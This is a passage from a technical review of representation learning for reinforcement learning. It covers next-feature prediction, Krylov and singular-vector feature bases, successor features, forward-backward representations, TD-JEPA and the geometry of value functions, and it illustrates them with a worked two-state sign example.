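| constant, n | 0 | m | 0 | m |
| m + n, m − n | 2.17m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair {constant, n} gives worse value estimates than m + n, even though only m + n has an error in predicting the next features. The root-mean-square error in value is 2.17 for the pair and 1.66 for m + n.

Parr and colleagues found the same failure in a version of blackjack with about 200 states. They tested proto-value functions, which are features that vary smoothly over a graph linking each state to its neighbours, and added them in the usual order, from smoothest to least smooth. The feature error was almost zero, but the features could not express the reward until the very last ones were in the set, and the value estimates were very poor until then.

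A second advantage of invariant features concerns whether TD learning reaches a solution at all. Real transitions average a function over next states, so they can't make it grow, but the fitted matrix F can. In a standard two-state example with no rewards, the first state always leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the training data contain both states equally often. Least squares then gives F = (1 × 2 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2, so the fitted model predicts that the feature will grow by 20 per cent per step. This growth more than offsets a discount factor of 0.9 (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), so under TD learning the weight diverges from any starting value except zero.

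Theorem 5.5 guarantees that a finite solution exists for invariant features. Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that TD learning also converges to this solution, even with data from another policy, if the features are normalised and uncorrelated over the data. The condition on correlation is necessary, as Baird's counterexample shows. Its features can express every possible value function, so they span an invariant subspace, but they are correlated in a way that makes the weights diverge. Ghosh and Bellemare's result suggests that next-feature prediction may help TD learning converge as well as improve accuracy. In a small simulated building, they trained networks with predictive losses, which produced approximately invariant, stable features.

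### A perfect value feature can be a poor predictor

Zero reward error and zero feature error are sufficient for an exact value estimate, but not necessary. Parr and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only feature is the true value function. A weight of 1 on that feature makes the Bellman error zero. Except in special cases, the feature doesn't exactly predict the reward or its own next value, but the two errors cancel.

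The original two-sign problem is one of the special cases, because its value function is a multiple of the eigenvector m. Suppose instead that the reward is m + n. The value function is then 2.17m + 5.26n. If this is the only feature, the best fits are F = 0.856 and b = 0.229, and the weight comes out as 0.229/(1 − 0.771) = 1, as it should. The two error terms are

Δ_R = 0.501m − 0.207n

γΔ_Φw = −0.501m + 0.207n

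The two terms sum to zero, although neither is small. A low prediction error is therefore one way to get good value features, but it isn't required. If an encoder already produced this feature, an auxiliary prediction loss would still push the encoder to change it.

The more demanding condition still has some merit. The true value function is a useful feature for only one reward and one policy, and an agent that had it would not need to learn. The pair m and n has no feature error and can express the value function for any reward that is a weighted sum of the two signs.

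### Features built from the reward

The split into two error terms suggests ways of constructing features. One is to start with the reward, which makes Δ_R zero, and then add whatever the model fails to predict. Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, proposed the Krylov basis, a standard tool for solving large systems of linear equations. Its features are the reward, the expected reward one step later, the expected reward two steps later and so on:

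r, Tr, T²r, …

The value function is a discounted sum of these terms. Because the agent can choose the weights freely, it never needs more terms than there are states. In the two-sign problem with reward m, the second term is 0.6m, a multiple of the first, so the basis stops after one feature and does not include the distractor n.

A related method computes the TD solution for the current features and adds its Bellman error as the next feature. *Analyzing Feature Generation for Value-Function Approximation* (Parr, Painter-Wakefield and colleagues, 2007) showed that each feature added this way is orthogonal to the earlier ones and tightens a bound on the approximation error. The 2008 paper adds a third method, which uses the model errors Δ_R and Δ_Φ as new features. It proves that all three methods generate the same set of value estimates at every stage if they start from the reward.

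With reward m + n, for instance, the Krylov basis begins with m + n and 0.6m + 0.9n. The Bellman-error method also begins with m + n. It fits a weight of 3.08, which leaves a Bellman error of −0.415(m − n), and adds this error as the second feature. Either pair of features can express every weighted sum of m and n, including the value function.

Petrik's analysis also explains why persistent features are attractive and why they can mislead. If the reward contains an eigenvector of T with coefficient c and eigenvalue λ, the value function contains the same eigenvector with coefficient

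c/(1 − γλ)

In the two-sign problem, this multiplies the constant by 10, n by 5.26, m by 2.17 and mn by 1.95. A reward of m + 0.4n would give a value function of about 2.17m + 2.11n, so a small but persistent part of the reward can contribute almost as much to the value function as the main part. If every eigenvector had the same share of the reward, the most persistent ones would be the best features to keep. But if the reward contains no n, neither does the value function, however persistent n is.

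Petrik tested this in a grid of two 10-by-10 rooms under a random policy. He made one of his three rewards orthogonal to the 190 most persistent eigenvectors. Features chosen by persistence failed on this reward, but it was the easiest of the three for methods that took the reward into account. On a smoother reward with a discount of 0.99, eigenvectors did better than the plain Krylov basis for the first ten features and clearly worse after that. Petrik attributes this to Krylov features capturing short-term behavior and eigenvectors capturing long-term behavior, and he recommends combining the Krylov basis with a few eigenvectors.

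The 2008 paper separates the two kinds of error in an experiment on a 50-state chain. With eigenvectors as features, all of the Bellman error was reward error. With Bellman-error features, the reward error was zero after the first feature, and the remaining Bellman error was all feature error. The Bellman-error features gave better estimates because a few eigenvectors could not express the reward. These experiments, like Petrik's, used exact transition probabilities, so they compare what the features can express, not how hard they are to learn.

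### Features built from the dynamics alone

Features built by starting from the reward are useful for that reward and policy, but may be useless for another. *Fast Feature Selection for Linear Value Function Approximation* (Behzadian, Gharatappeh and Petrik, 2019) derives most of its features from the transition matrix and adds the reward only at the end. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by a singular value. Keeping the k terms with the largest singular values gives the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix. The features are the left singular vectors of those k terms, plus the reward.

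With these features, the reward error is zero because the reward is one of them. The part of T that the k singular vectors leave out is no larger than the next singular value, σₖ₊₁, which also limits the feature error if the features are orthonormal. By Theorem 4.1, the Bellman error is then at most γσₖ₊₁ times the size of the weight vector. Behzadian and colleagues note that the size of the weights depends on the problem, and they have no general bound for it.

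If the transition matrix has rank k, the estimate is exact. By the Bellman equation, v − r = γTv, so the value function is the reward plus something that T produces, and the k singular vectors can express anything T produces. Experiments on random 100-state problems with transition matrices of rank 40 confirmed this, with the Bellman error falling to zero at 40 features. The Krylov basis was better with few features but became numerically unstable with many.

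The features need to include the reward. The transition matrix of the two-sign problem is symmetric, so its singular vectors are the same as its eigenvectors, and the two largest singular values belong to the constant and n. Those two features alone give a value estimate of zero. Selecting features by how much of the dynamics they explain favours a persistent distractor, in this case n. Adding the reward, m, as a third feature makes the estimate exact.

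Features also need to keep TD learning stable. Ghosh and Bellemare show that it can diverge with singular-vector features, because the closest low-rank approximation to a matrix need not preserve its eigenvalues. In their four-room test, the singular vectors of a related matrix, which sums discounted visits to future states, had low approximation error but were unstable for most small numbers of features. An invariant basis was always stable, but needed about ten times as much data to estimate accurately. *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2023) develops a loss function for learning singular vectors without computing the decomposition directly.

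### Action values

The theory so far covers state values under one policy, but most agents need action values. Parr and colleagues extend Theorem 3.1 to action values by treating each state-action pair as a single state. Under a fixed policy, the pair (s, a) leads to (s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. These pairs form an ordinary chain of states with rewards, so the theorem applies unchanged. LSTDQ, which computes the linear TD solution for action values from a batch of data, therefore finds the exact action values of the best linear model of that chain. Song and colleagues later extended Theorem 4.1 in the same way.

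Here the prediction target is the feature vector of the next state-action pair, so it depends on the policy. The next-latent losses in many deep agents differ because their target leaves out the next action.

Song and colleagues give an example where this difference matters. The state is a number x, which is also the only feature. Neither of the two actions changes the state. The first earns a reward of x and the second −x. A separate linear model for each action predicts the next feature and the reward perfectly. But the best policy takes the first action when x is positive and the second when it is negative, so the optimal value is |x|/(1 − γ), which is not a multiple of x.

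The error reappears when the target includes the next action. Suppose each action has its own copy of the feature, so the features are (x, 0) for the first action and (0, x) for the second. If the agent takes the first action and then follows the best policy, the next features are (1, 0) from x = 1 and (0, −1) from x = −1. The inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are opposites, so a linear predictor must give opposite outputs, but the next features are not opposites. Δ_Φ is therefore not zero for the best policy, even though each action's own model is perfect.

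*Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) similarly shows that TD learning on transitions imagined by the best linear model for each action generally does not have the same solution as TD learning on real transitions, even when both start from the same distribution of states. The solutions are the same when the imagined transitions come from the best nonlinear model.

### Learning a linear encoder

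Minimising Δ_Φ over the features is awkward because the features appear on both sides, as the inputs to the prediction and as its target. Song and colleagues avoid this by predicting the next raw input instead. Let X be the matrix of raw inputs, such as pixels, for each state-action pair. A linear encoder E produces the features Φ = XE. They call the encoder predictively optimal if linear decoders D and d can recover the expected next raw input and the reward:

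ΦD = TX and Φd = r

where T now gives the transitions between state-action pairs under the policy. A predictively optimal encoder always gives zero Bellman error. The second equation makes the reward error zero. Multiplying the first by E gives ΦDE = TXE = TΦ, so the features span an invariant subspace and the feature error is zero as well.

The condition is stronger than value estimation requires. If the raw inputs are m and n, the encoder has to keep both signs because it must predict the next n. The last step of the proof also requires a linear encoder, and Song and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails for nonlinear encoders in general. The equivalence of Theorem 3.1 still motivates current deep agents, including those in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) and *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations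 via Latent Dynamics* (2026). Both papers pair it with a bound on value error.

Song and colleagues tested their encoder on a simulated pendulum that an agent must keep upright. The encoder reduced a pair of images, with 3,640 pixels in total, to 50 features. For most sizes of training set, the resulting policies balanced the pendulum for longer than policies based on hand-designed features of the true angle and angular velocity. They also did better than policies based on random projections, which are random weighted sums of the pixels.

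A second test used images of handwritten digits to represent the 203 states of a blackjack game. With up to 6,000 training episodes, the encoder gave better value estimates than a table with a separate entry for each true state. Random projections of the same images also beat the table, so this advantage came from having fewer quantities to estimate, not from prediction. When each digit was drawn at random from ten different images, the encoder outperformed random projections by a wide margin, which is clearer evidence that prediction helps.

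Since the encoder and the value head are both linear, the final estimate is a weighted sum of pixels, and the agent could learn those weights directly. Behzadian and Petrik explain in *Low-rank Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning* that restricting the agent to a few features may work better when data is limited, because it reduces the risk of fitting thousands of weights to noise. With unlimited data, the raw pixels would do at least as well as any features computed linearly from them. The paper also shows that Song and colleagues' algorithm in effect searches for a low-rank approximation of the transition model, so it should work well when a good approximation exists, even if no encoder is predictively optimal.

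The search can get stuck in poor local solutions, a problem the singular value decomposition avoids. Behzadian and colleagues compared the two methods on balancing a pole from images, with 50 features each. The methods produced about equally good policies from large training sets, but the singular-vector method produced better ones from small sets. It also ran ten times faster with 600 training episodes.

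## Successor representations and successor features

In the linear theory, an agent predicts its features one step ahead, and solving the Bellman equation turns those predictions into long-term values. The agent can also learn the long-term predictions directly. The solution v = (I − γT)⁻¹r separates the rewards, in r, from the dynamics under the agent's policy, in the matrix (I − γT)⁻¹. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this matrix as a way of representing states and called it the successor representation.

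### Discounted visits to future states

The matrix is the sum of an infinite series:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …

The entry of Tᵏ in row s and column j is the probability of being in state j, k steps after state s. The same entry of M is therefore the expected number of visits to j from now on, with later visits counting for less. In the two-sign problem, with a discount of 0.9, the matrix is

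| Present state | Visits to (+, +) | (+, −) | (−, +) | (−, −) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 4.85 | 1.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
| (+, −) | 1.24 | 4.85 | 1.13 | 2.79 |
| (−, +) | 2.79 | 1.13 | 4.85 | 1.24 |
| (−, −) | 1.13 | 2.79 | 1.24 | 4.85 |

The value of a state is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for its column. For (+, +) and the reward m, this gives 4.85 + 1.24 − 2.79 − 1.13 = 2.17, as before.

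An agent can learn M without knowing T. Multiplying M = (I − γT)⁻¹ by I − γT and rearranging gives M = I + γTM, or for a single entry

M(s, j) = 1[s = j] + γE[M(s′, j)]

where 1[s = j] is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman equation in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in j. TD learning then applies without modification:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η(1[s = j] + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j))

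One transition updates the whole row for s. Suppose all entries start at zero and η is 0.1. After a first step from (+, +), the estimate of visits from (+, +) to itself is 0.1. If the agent later moves from (−, +) to (+, +), the row for (−, +) changes in two places: the entry for (−, +) rises by 0.1, and the entry for (+, +) rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) places the successor representation between model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods such as Q-learning store values and have to relearn them when the reward changes. Model-based methods simulate possible futures with a learned model, which is flexible but slow. An agent with a successor representation stores long-term predictions but can recalculate every value at once from a new list of rewards.

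### Similar successors, similar representations

Dayan argued that how far an agent should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are, and that the representation should reflect this. The formula for value shows why. The difference in value between two states is

V(s) − V(s̃) = Σⱼ (M(s, j) − M(s̃, j)) r(j)

If two states have nearly equal rows in the successor representation matrix, their values are nearly equal too, whatever the reward. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close on a map, but their rows differ if the path around the wall is long, so an agent should not assume that they have similar values.

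In the two-sign problem, the row for (+, +) is at a distance of 2.9 from the row for (−, +), which has the same n, and 5.6 from the row for (+, −), which has the same m. An agent that follows successor similarity would therefore generalise more between states that share the distractor n, even though states that share m have exactly the same value. This would be the right choice if the reward were n.

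The eigenvalues of M explain the preference. M has the same eigenvectors as T, and its eigenvalues are the factors 1/(1 − γλ) from Petrik's analysis: 10 for the constant, 5.26 for n, 2.17 for m and 1.95 for mn. The eigenvalue of n is 1.5 times that of m in T, but 2.4 times in M. A two-dimensional encoder approximates M best by keeping the constant and n. These are also the slowest functions, and they resemble the ones that proto-value functions select.

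### From visits to features

A table of visits is impractical when there are many states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), add up feature vectors instead of visits. Suppose the expected reward for each transition is a weighted sum of its features, r = φ · w. Then

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …]

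= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w

= ψ(s, a) · w

The vector of successor features, ψ(s, a), satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of the reward, ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γψ(s′, a′)], so an agent can learn it by temporal-difference (TD) learning. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ(s, a) lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state.

With the features m and n, the successor features in the two-sign problem are 2.17m and 5.26n. The weights (1, 0) give the value for the original reward. If the reward changed to n − m, the agent could immediately compute the new value, 5.26n − 2.17m, using the weights (−1, 1).

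Any reward satisfies the assumption that reward is linear in the features if one of the features is the reward itself. But that feature helps only with similar rewards. To reuse successor features for later rewards, an agent needs features whose linear combinations can also express those rewards.

With a single reward and fixed features, successor features do not improve value estimates. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that linear TD learning and linear successor-feature learning produce the same value estimates after every update if they start from matching weights, train on the same transitions and use features that express the reward exactly. Long-horizon prediction, like next-feature prediction, can therefore help only by changing the encoder. This is why Wang and colleagues could include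 successor features among the auxiliary tasks in their maze study.

### A range of horizons

The next-latent loss and the successor-feature loss differ in one number. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, train a predictor P on a loss that, for a fixed policy, has the form

L = ‖P(φ(s), a) − sg(φ(s′) + γP(φ(s′), a′))‖²

where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. With γ = 0, the second part of the target disappears and this is ordinary next-latent prediction. With γ above zero, the best prediction is the expected discounted sum of all latents from the next state onwards, which is the latent's own successor features without the present step.

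They also show that minimising this kind of long-horizon error amounts to predicting the latent at a randomly chosen future time. The time is one step ahead with probability 1 − γ, two steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ and so on, so the average is 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the two-sign problem the expected latents at that random time are

| γ in the loss | Average steps ahead | If the latent is m | If the latent is n | Ratio of n to m |
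|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60m | 0.90n | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43m | 0.82n | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.13m | 0.47n | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.015m | 0.083n | 5.6 |

A longer horizon gives more weight to features that change slowly. This helps if the reward depends on one of them, such as an agent's position in a building, but hurts if they are distractors.

The horizon matters only because encoders are limited and predictions are imperfect. If the features span an invariant subspace, with TΦ = ΦF, their successor features are Φ(I − γF)⁻¹, so a linear head can predict those exactly too. The converse holds when the features are linearly independent, so if a linear head can predict such features perfectly at one horizon, it can do so at every horizon. Both {constant, n} and {constant, m} can be predicted perfectly, so prediction error at either horizon can't show which pair can express the reward.

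### Reusing old policies

Successor features make it cheap to evaluate an old policy on a new reward. Suppose an agent has learned policies for several earlier rewards and stored the successor features ψᵢ of each policy πᵢ. When a new reward with weights w arrives, the agent computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w, the action values of each old policy under the new reward. Barreto and colleagues combine them by generalised policy improvement, which takes the action that looks best under any of the old policies:

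π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the new policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. If the agent takes an action and then switches to whichever old policy has the highest value in the next state, it does at least as well as it would by sticking to any one of them. Repeating this argument at every later step proves the result. The new policy can be strictly better than all the old ones because it can follow different policies in different states.

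A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. If the old policies were optimal for rewards with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, the loss in any state is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The agent should thus do well on a reward close to one it has already solved. The bound is loose, though. The returns of any two policies differ by at most 2φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ), so even with exact estimates the bound is informative only if some old weight vector is closer to w than the zero vector is.

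Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-room building, where the agent picks up or avoids three classes of object on its way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 transitions, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. With successor features and generalised policy improvement, the agent's average return was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method, whose return was about twice that of Q-learning. One version of the agent was given features that expressed the rewards exactly. Other versions scored nothing during the first 20 tasks, while they learned features from data, but still seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with exact features. The researchers suggest this was because the learned features were active in more of the environment and so gave a denser training signal.

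In a second experiment, a deep version of the agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm. It trained on only four of 12 target positions. While it trained on one target, its performance also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on. The researchers supplied the features, which were the negated distances to all 12 targets. The result is good evidence for reusing policies, but it does not show whether an encoder can learn features for rewards its designers did not anticipate.

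### When the policy changes

Successor features are specific to one policy. If the agent's policy changes, it visits different states, and the stored sums are wrong even if the environment and the reward stay the same. Suppose a new policy in the two-sign problem kept m unchanged with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The eigenvalue of m would rise to 0.8 and its value to m/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57m, but the old successor features would still give 2.17m. A change in the environment's transitions causes the same kind of error. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which people also had difficulty revaluing their options after such changes.

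Generalised policy improvement avoids part of the problem because it uses each set of successor features only to evaluate the policy they came from, and that evaluation remains valid under a new reward. But the combined policy has its own successor features, which the agent has yet to learn.

Lehnert and Littman asked which encoders produce latents that remain useful when the best policy changes. They call a latent value-predictive if a linear head can compute the action values of one particular policy from it, and reward-predictive if the latent determines the expected reward after any sequence of actions.

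In one of their examples, states A and B have equal action values under a policy that chooses actions at random, so a value-predictive encoder may merge them. But action a is best in state A and action b is best in state B, and an agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot learn this. A reward-predictive encoder keeps the states separate, because the actions b, a, a, … lead to expected rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5, … from A and 0, 1, 1, … from B.

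Successor features can train either kind of latent, depending on how an agent uses them. In Barreto and colleagues' method, ψ is itself a set of value-predictive features for its policy. Lehnert and Littman instead require the latent to predict its own successor features, with a separate matrix Gₐ for each action, as well as the reward:

φ(s)ᵀGₐ ≈ ψ(s, a) and φ(s)ᵀwₐ ≈ r(s, a)

This removes the dependence on the policy, because the matrices Gₐ contain enough information to recover the one-step transitions between latents for each action. They proved that if each latent only identifies which group a state belongs to, and both conditions hold exactly for one policy that acts on the latent, then the conditions hold for every such policy. The encoder then merges only bisimilar states, meaning states that have the same expected reward and the same probability of entering each group when the same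 action is taken.

For approximate predictions, they bound the error of a linear value estimate by

(ε_r + γε_p‖v‖)/(1 − γ)

where ε_r is the largest error in predicting the reward, ε_p is the largest error in predicting the next latent after a given action, and v is the list of value weights. These are the same two errors as in Parr and colleagues' formula, now for every policy that acts on the latent. Lehnert and Littman state the bound for any real-valued latent, but in that generality it fails for Song and colleagues' example, in which each action's model is perfect and the optimal value is still not a multiple of the feature x. It does hold when the latent labels groups of states, since a linear head can then give each group any value.

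The training loss adds the squared errors of both predictions to a term that keeps the latents close to unit length, and it treats the successor-feature target as a constant. Lehnert and Littman compared this loss with a one-step version in a 100-cell grid world with 80-dimensional latents. The successor-feature loss gave smaller errors in predicting rewards and the one-step loss gave smaller errors in predicting values, but they judged the differences insignificant.

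One experiment tested transfer between two mazes with different goals and barriers. Encoders trained in the first maze compressed its 100 cells to 50 dimensions, and the agent reused them unchanged in the second. With the reward-predictive encoder, the agent often found a near-optimal route of at most 22 steps and needed less data than an agent that learned a model of all 100 cells. With the value-predictive encoder, almost every attempt failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

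A more precise test used a combination lock with three dials of five digits each. During training, the right dial spun at random and had no effect on reward, so the 125 states could be compressed to 25. In the first test, the winning combination was new and the left dial turned the other way, but the right dial was still irrelevant. Q-learning with the reward-predictive latents learned almost as fast as with a hand-coded encoder that ignored the right dial, while value-predictive latents made it slower than no compression. In the second test, the middle dial spun at random and the right dial mattered. The reward-predictive latents, which had discarded the right dial, did worse than no compression.

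| Latent | Policy it trained on | New rewards | New transitions | Other policies | Transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-predictive | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Successor features | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Reward-predictive | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bisimulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table gives Lehnert and Littman's summary of what each latent representation supports. A "yes" in the columns for new rewards and transitions holds only if the new task treats the same states as equivalent, as the second lock shows.

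*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trains a latent model only to predict the value of reaching many different goals, then uses it for planning. The value of reaching a goal depends on how many steps away it is, so a latent that predicts it for every goal has to retain much of what a successor representation records. On 17 datasets with state inputs, the mean success rate was 63.2 per cent, against 32.9 per cent for the strongest non-hierarchical model-free methods. Requiring accurate next-latent predictions as well lowered success. Because the value function covers many goals, these results are weaker evidence for predicting the value of a single reward than they first appear.

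### One representation for many rewards

Lehnert and Littman's latents still leave the agent to work out a new policy for each task. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, try to do this work in advance. Their forward-backward representation learns long-term predictions for a whole family of policies, indexed by a vector z. A forward network F describes where the agent will go from a state and action, and a backward network B describes how the agent can reach a state and action. Training aims to satisfy two conditions:

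M_z(s, a; s″, a″) = F(s, a, z) · B(s″, a″) ρ(s″, a″)

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

Here M_z gives the discounted future visits under policy π_z, and ρ is the distribution of the training data. When a reward arrives, the agent sets z to the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over the data. Adding up the rewards of all future visits then gives

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The policy π_z already picks the action that maximises this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own action values. It is therefore optimal for the new reward without planning or further training.

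The loss is a TD error for the successor representation:

L = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(s″, a″) − γ sg(F(s′, a′, z) · B(s″, a″)))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z) · B(s, a)]

where (s″, a″) is an independent sample from the data and a′ is the action of π_z in s′. The last term raises the predicted number of visits to the present pair, and the squared term makes the remaining predictions consistent from one step to the next.

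In experiments on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the method with its best number of dimensions matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. It could also handle tasks specified after training, such as reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden places. With 25 dimensions, however, the agent in the discrete maze often stopped right next to its goal. Touati and Ollivier explain that using few dimensions favours the slow functions with the largest eigenvalues, which blurs local detail.

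They also note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. With two dimensions in the two-sign problem, the best approximation keeps the constant and n. The average of m times either one is zero, so z is zero and the agent assigns every action the same value. One remedy they propose is to train B only on the parts of the state that can affect reward. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they used the agent's position on the screen.

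Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the errors in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also found that the usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge does not apply during training, because F and the policy depend on each other. In an example with three states, the error in predicted visits was still about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

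Their alternative predicts visits only under the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state example, all its errors were below one in ten million. Its average return or success rate was higher than the forward-backward method's in eight of ten benchmark domains, though several of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

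### Long-horizon prediction entirely in latent space

TD-JEPA also learns policies for rewards it has not seen, but it does so by predicting latents. The predictor takes z as an extra input, and its target uses the action that π_z would choose:

L = ‖P(φ(s), a, z) − sg(χ(s′) + γP(φ(s′), a′, z))‖²

The encoder φ supplies the input, and a second encoder, χ, supplies the features to predict. Bagatella and colleagues separate the two because a robot may need its joint angles to predict its movements, while its rewards depend only on where it is in a building. A corresponding loss, with the encoders' roles reversed, trains χ. Because both encoders could collapse, the method includes a term that keeps each encoder's dimensions distinct. At test time, the agent fits the new reward as a weighted sum of the features in χ, uses the weights as z, and takes the action with the highest P(φ(s), a, z) ·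 z.

Under simplifying assumptions, including linear predictors and symmetric transitions, Bagatella and colleagues show that training on this loss moves the encoders in the same direction as a loss for approximating the successor representation, and that this second loss bounds the value error for the worst possible reward of a given size. In the two-sign problem, if an encoder keeps the constant and n, its value error is largest when the reward is m, at 2.17 times the size of the reward. If it keeps the constant and m, the worst reward is n, and the error is 5.26 times the size of the reward. Keeping n is therefore the right choice when future rewards are unknown, and n is a distractor only when the reward is m.

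Bagatella and colleagues evaluated TD-JEPA on 65 tasks from the ExoRL and OGBench benchmark suites. Among the comparison methods, BYOL predicts latents one step ahead and BYOL-γ predicts them over a long horizon, both under the policy that collected the data.

| Benchmark and input | BYOL | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExoRL, images (return out of 1,000) | 514 | 582 | 629 | 456 |
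| ExoRL, state variables (return out of 1,000) | 619 | 645 | 661 | 648 |
| OGBench, images (success, %) | 40.3 | 41.6 | 41.3 | 39.9 |
| OGBench, state variables (success, %) | 26.4 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 39.0 |

Lengthening the horizon beyond one step improved the average in every row. Predicting under the agent's own policies improved it further in three of the four. The exception was OGBench with images, and Bagatella and colleagues note that OGBench's data come from fairly expert behavior, which is already worth predicting. These agents used their latents to express new rewards as well as to process observations, so the results do not show that a longer horizon would help when prediction is only an auxiliary loss for a single reward.

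The size of the gains is also uncertain. When Zheng and colleagues reimplemented the methods with shared settings where possible, TD-JEPA's average returns with state variables were 316 on the ExoRL walker, 185 on the cheetah and 461 on the quadruped. Bagatella and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, reported 785, 689 and 691. The forward-backward method's returns were also lower in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, by more than half on all three robots, so the discrepancy is not specific to TD-JEPA.

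## The geometry of value functions and what a representation should span

Successor features describe one policy at a time, but an agent changes its policy many times as it learns. Even with a single reward, its encoder has to support a series of value functions. One approach is to look for features that approximate the value function of every possible policy as closely as possible. The best features depend on the shape of the set of value functions.

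### The value polytope

In a problem with n states, a value function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves that the value functions of all policies, including policies that choose actions at random, together form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. This polytope can have dents and can intersect itself.

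A problem with two states is small enough to draw. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state. The reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the discount is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 |
| switch | stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 1 |
| switch | switch | 2/3 | 4/3 |

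On a graph with one axis per state, these are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the values of randomised policies fill in the rest. The optimal value function is (1, 2), since no policy has a higher value in either state.

The main step in the proof is the line theorem. If we fix the policy in every state except one and vary it there, the value function moves along a straight line segment. Suppose a policy with rewards r and transitions T has value function V, and a second policy, with r′, T′ and V′, differs from it only in state s. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

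V′ − V = (I − γT)⁻¹(r′ − r + γ(T′ − T)V′)

The bracket is zero in every state except s, because the two policies behave identically elsewhere. The difference between their value functions is therefore a multiple of the column of the successor matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ that lists the discounted visits to s from each state. This column is the same whatever the second policy does in s, so all the resulting value functions lie on one line. The column has no negative entries, so the values of all states rise or fall together.

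For the policy that stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, the column for visits to state 1 is (2, 1). Changing the action in state 1 moves the value function in that direction, from (0, 1) to (2/3, 4/3). But the distance moved is not proportional to the probability of the new action. If the agent always stays in state 2 and switches from state 1 half the time, the value function is (2/3, 2), which is two thirds of the way from (0, 2) to (1, 2).

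Mixing two policies that differ in several states can trace a curve of value functions. But by applying the line theorem to one state after another, Dadashi and colleagues showed that every value function lies in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' value functions, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The polytope may fill only part of the hull. In a two-state problem about replacing an engine, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an area of 28.00 for the polytope and 39.36 for the hull. The survey also shows that the first thirteen estimates from value iteration, which repeatedly replaces all estimates with their targets under the best action, were outside the polytope. An encoder may therefore have to support estimates that are not the value function of any policy.

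### Minimising the worst error

With d features and a linear value head, an agent can express every weighted sum of the features. These sums form a flat subspace that passes through the origin, and the best estimate of a value function is the closest point in the subspace. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, define the representation learning problem as finding the encoder φ with the smallest worst-case error over all policies π:

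min_φ max_π ‖V̂_φ^π − V^π‖²

Here V̂_φ^π is the closest estimate to V^π that the features can express. The maximum rules out the trivial solution of using one policy's value function as the only feature, unless that feature also approximates the other policies' value functions well.

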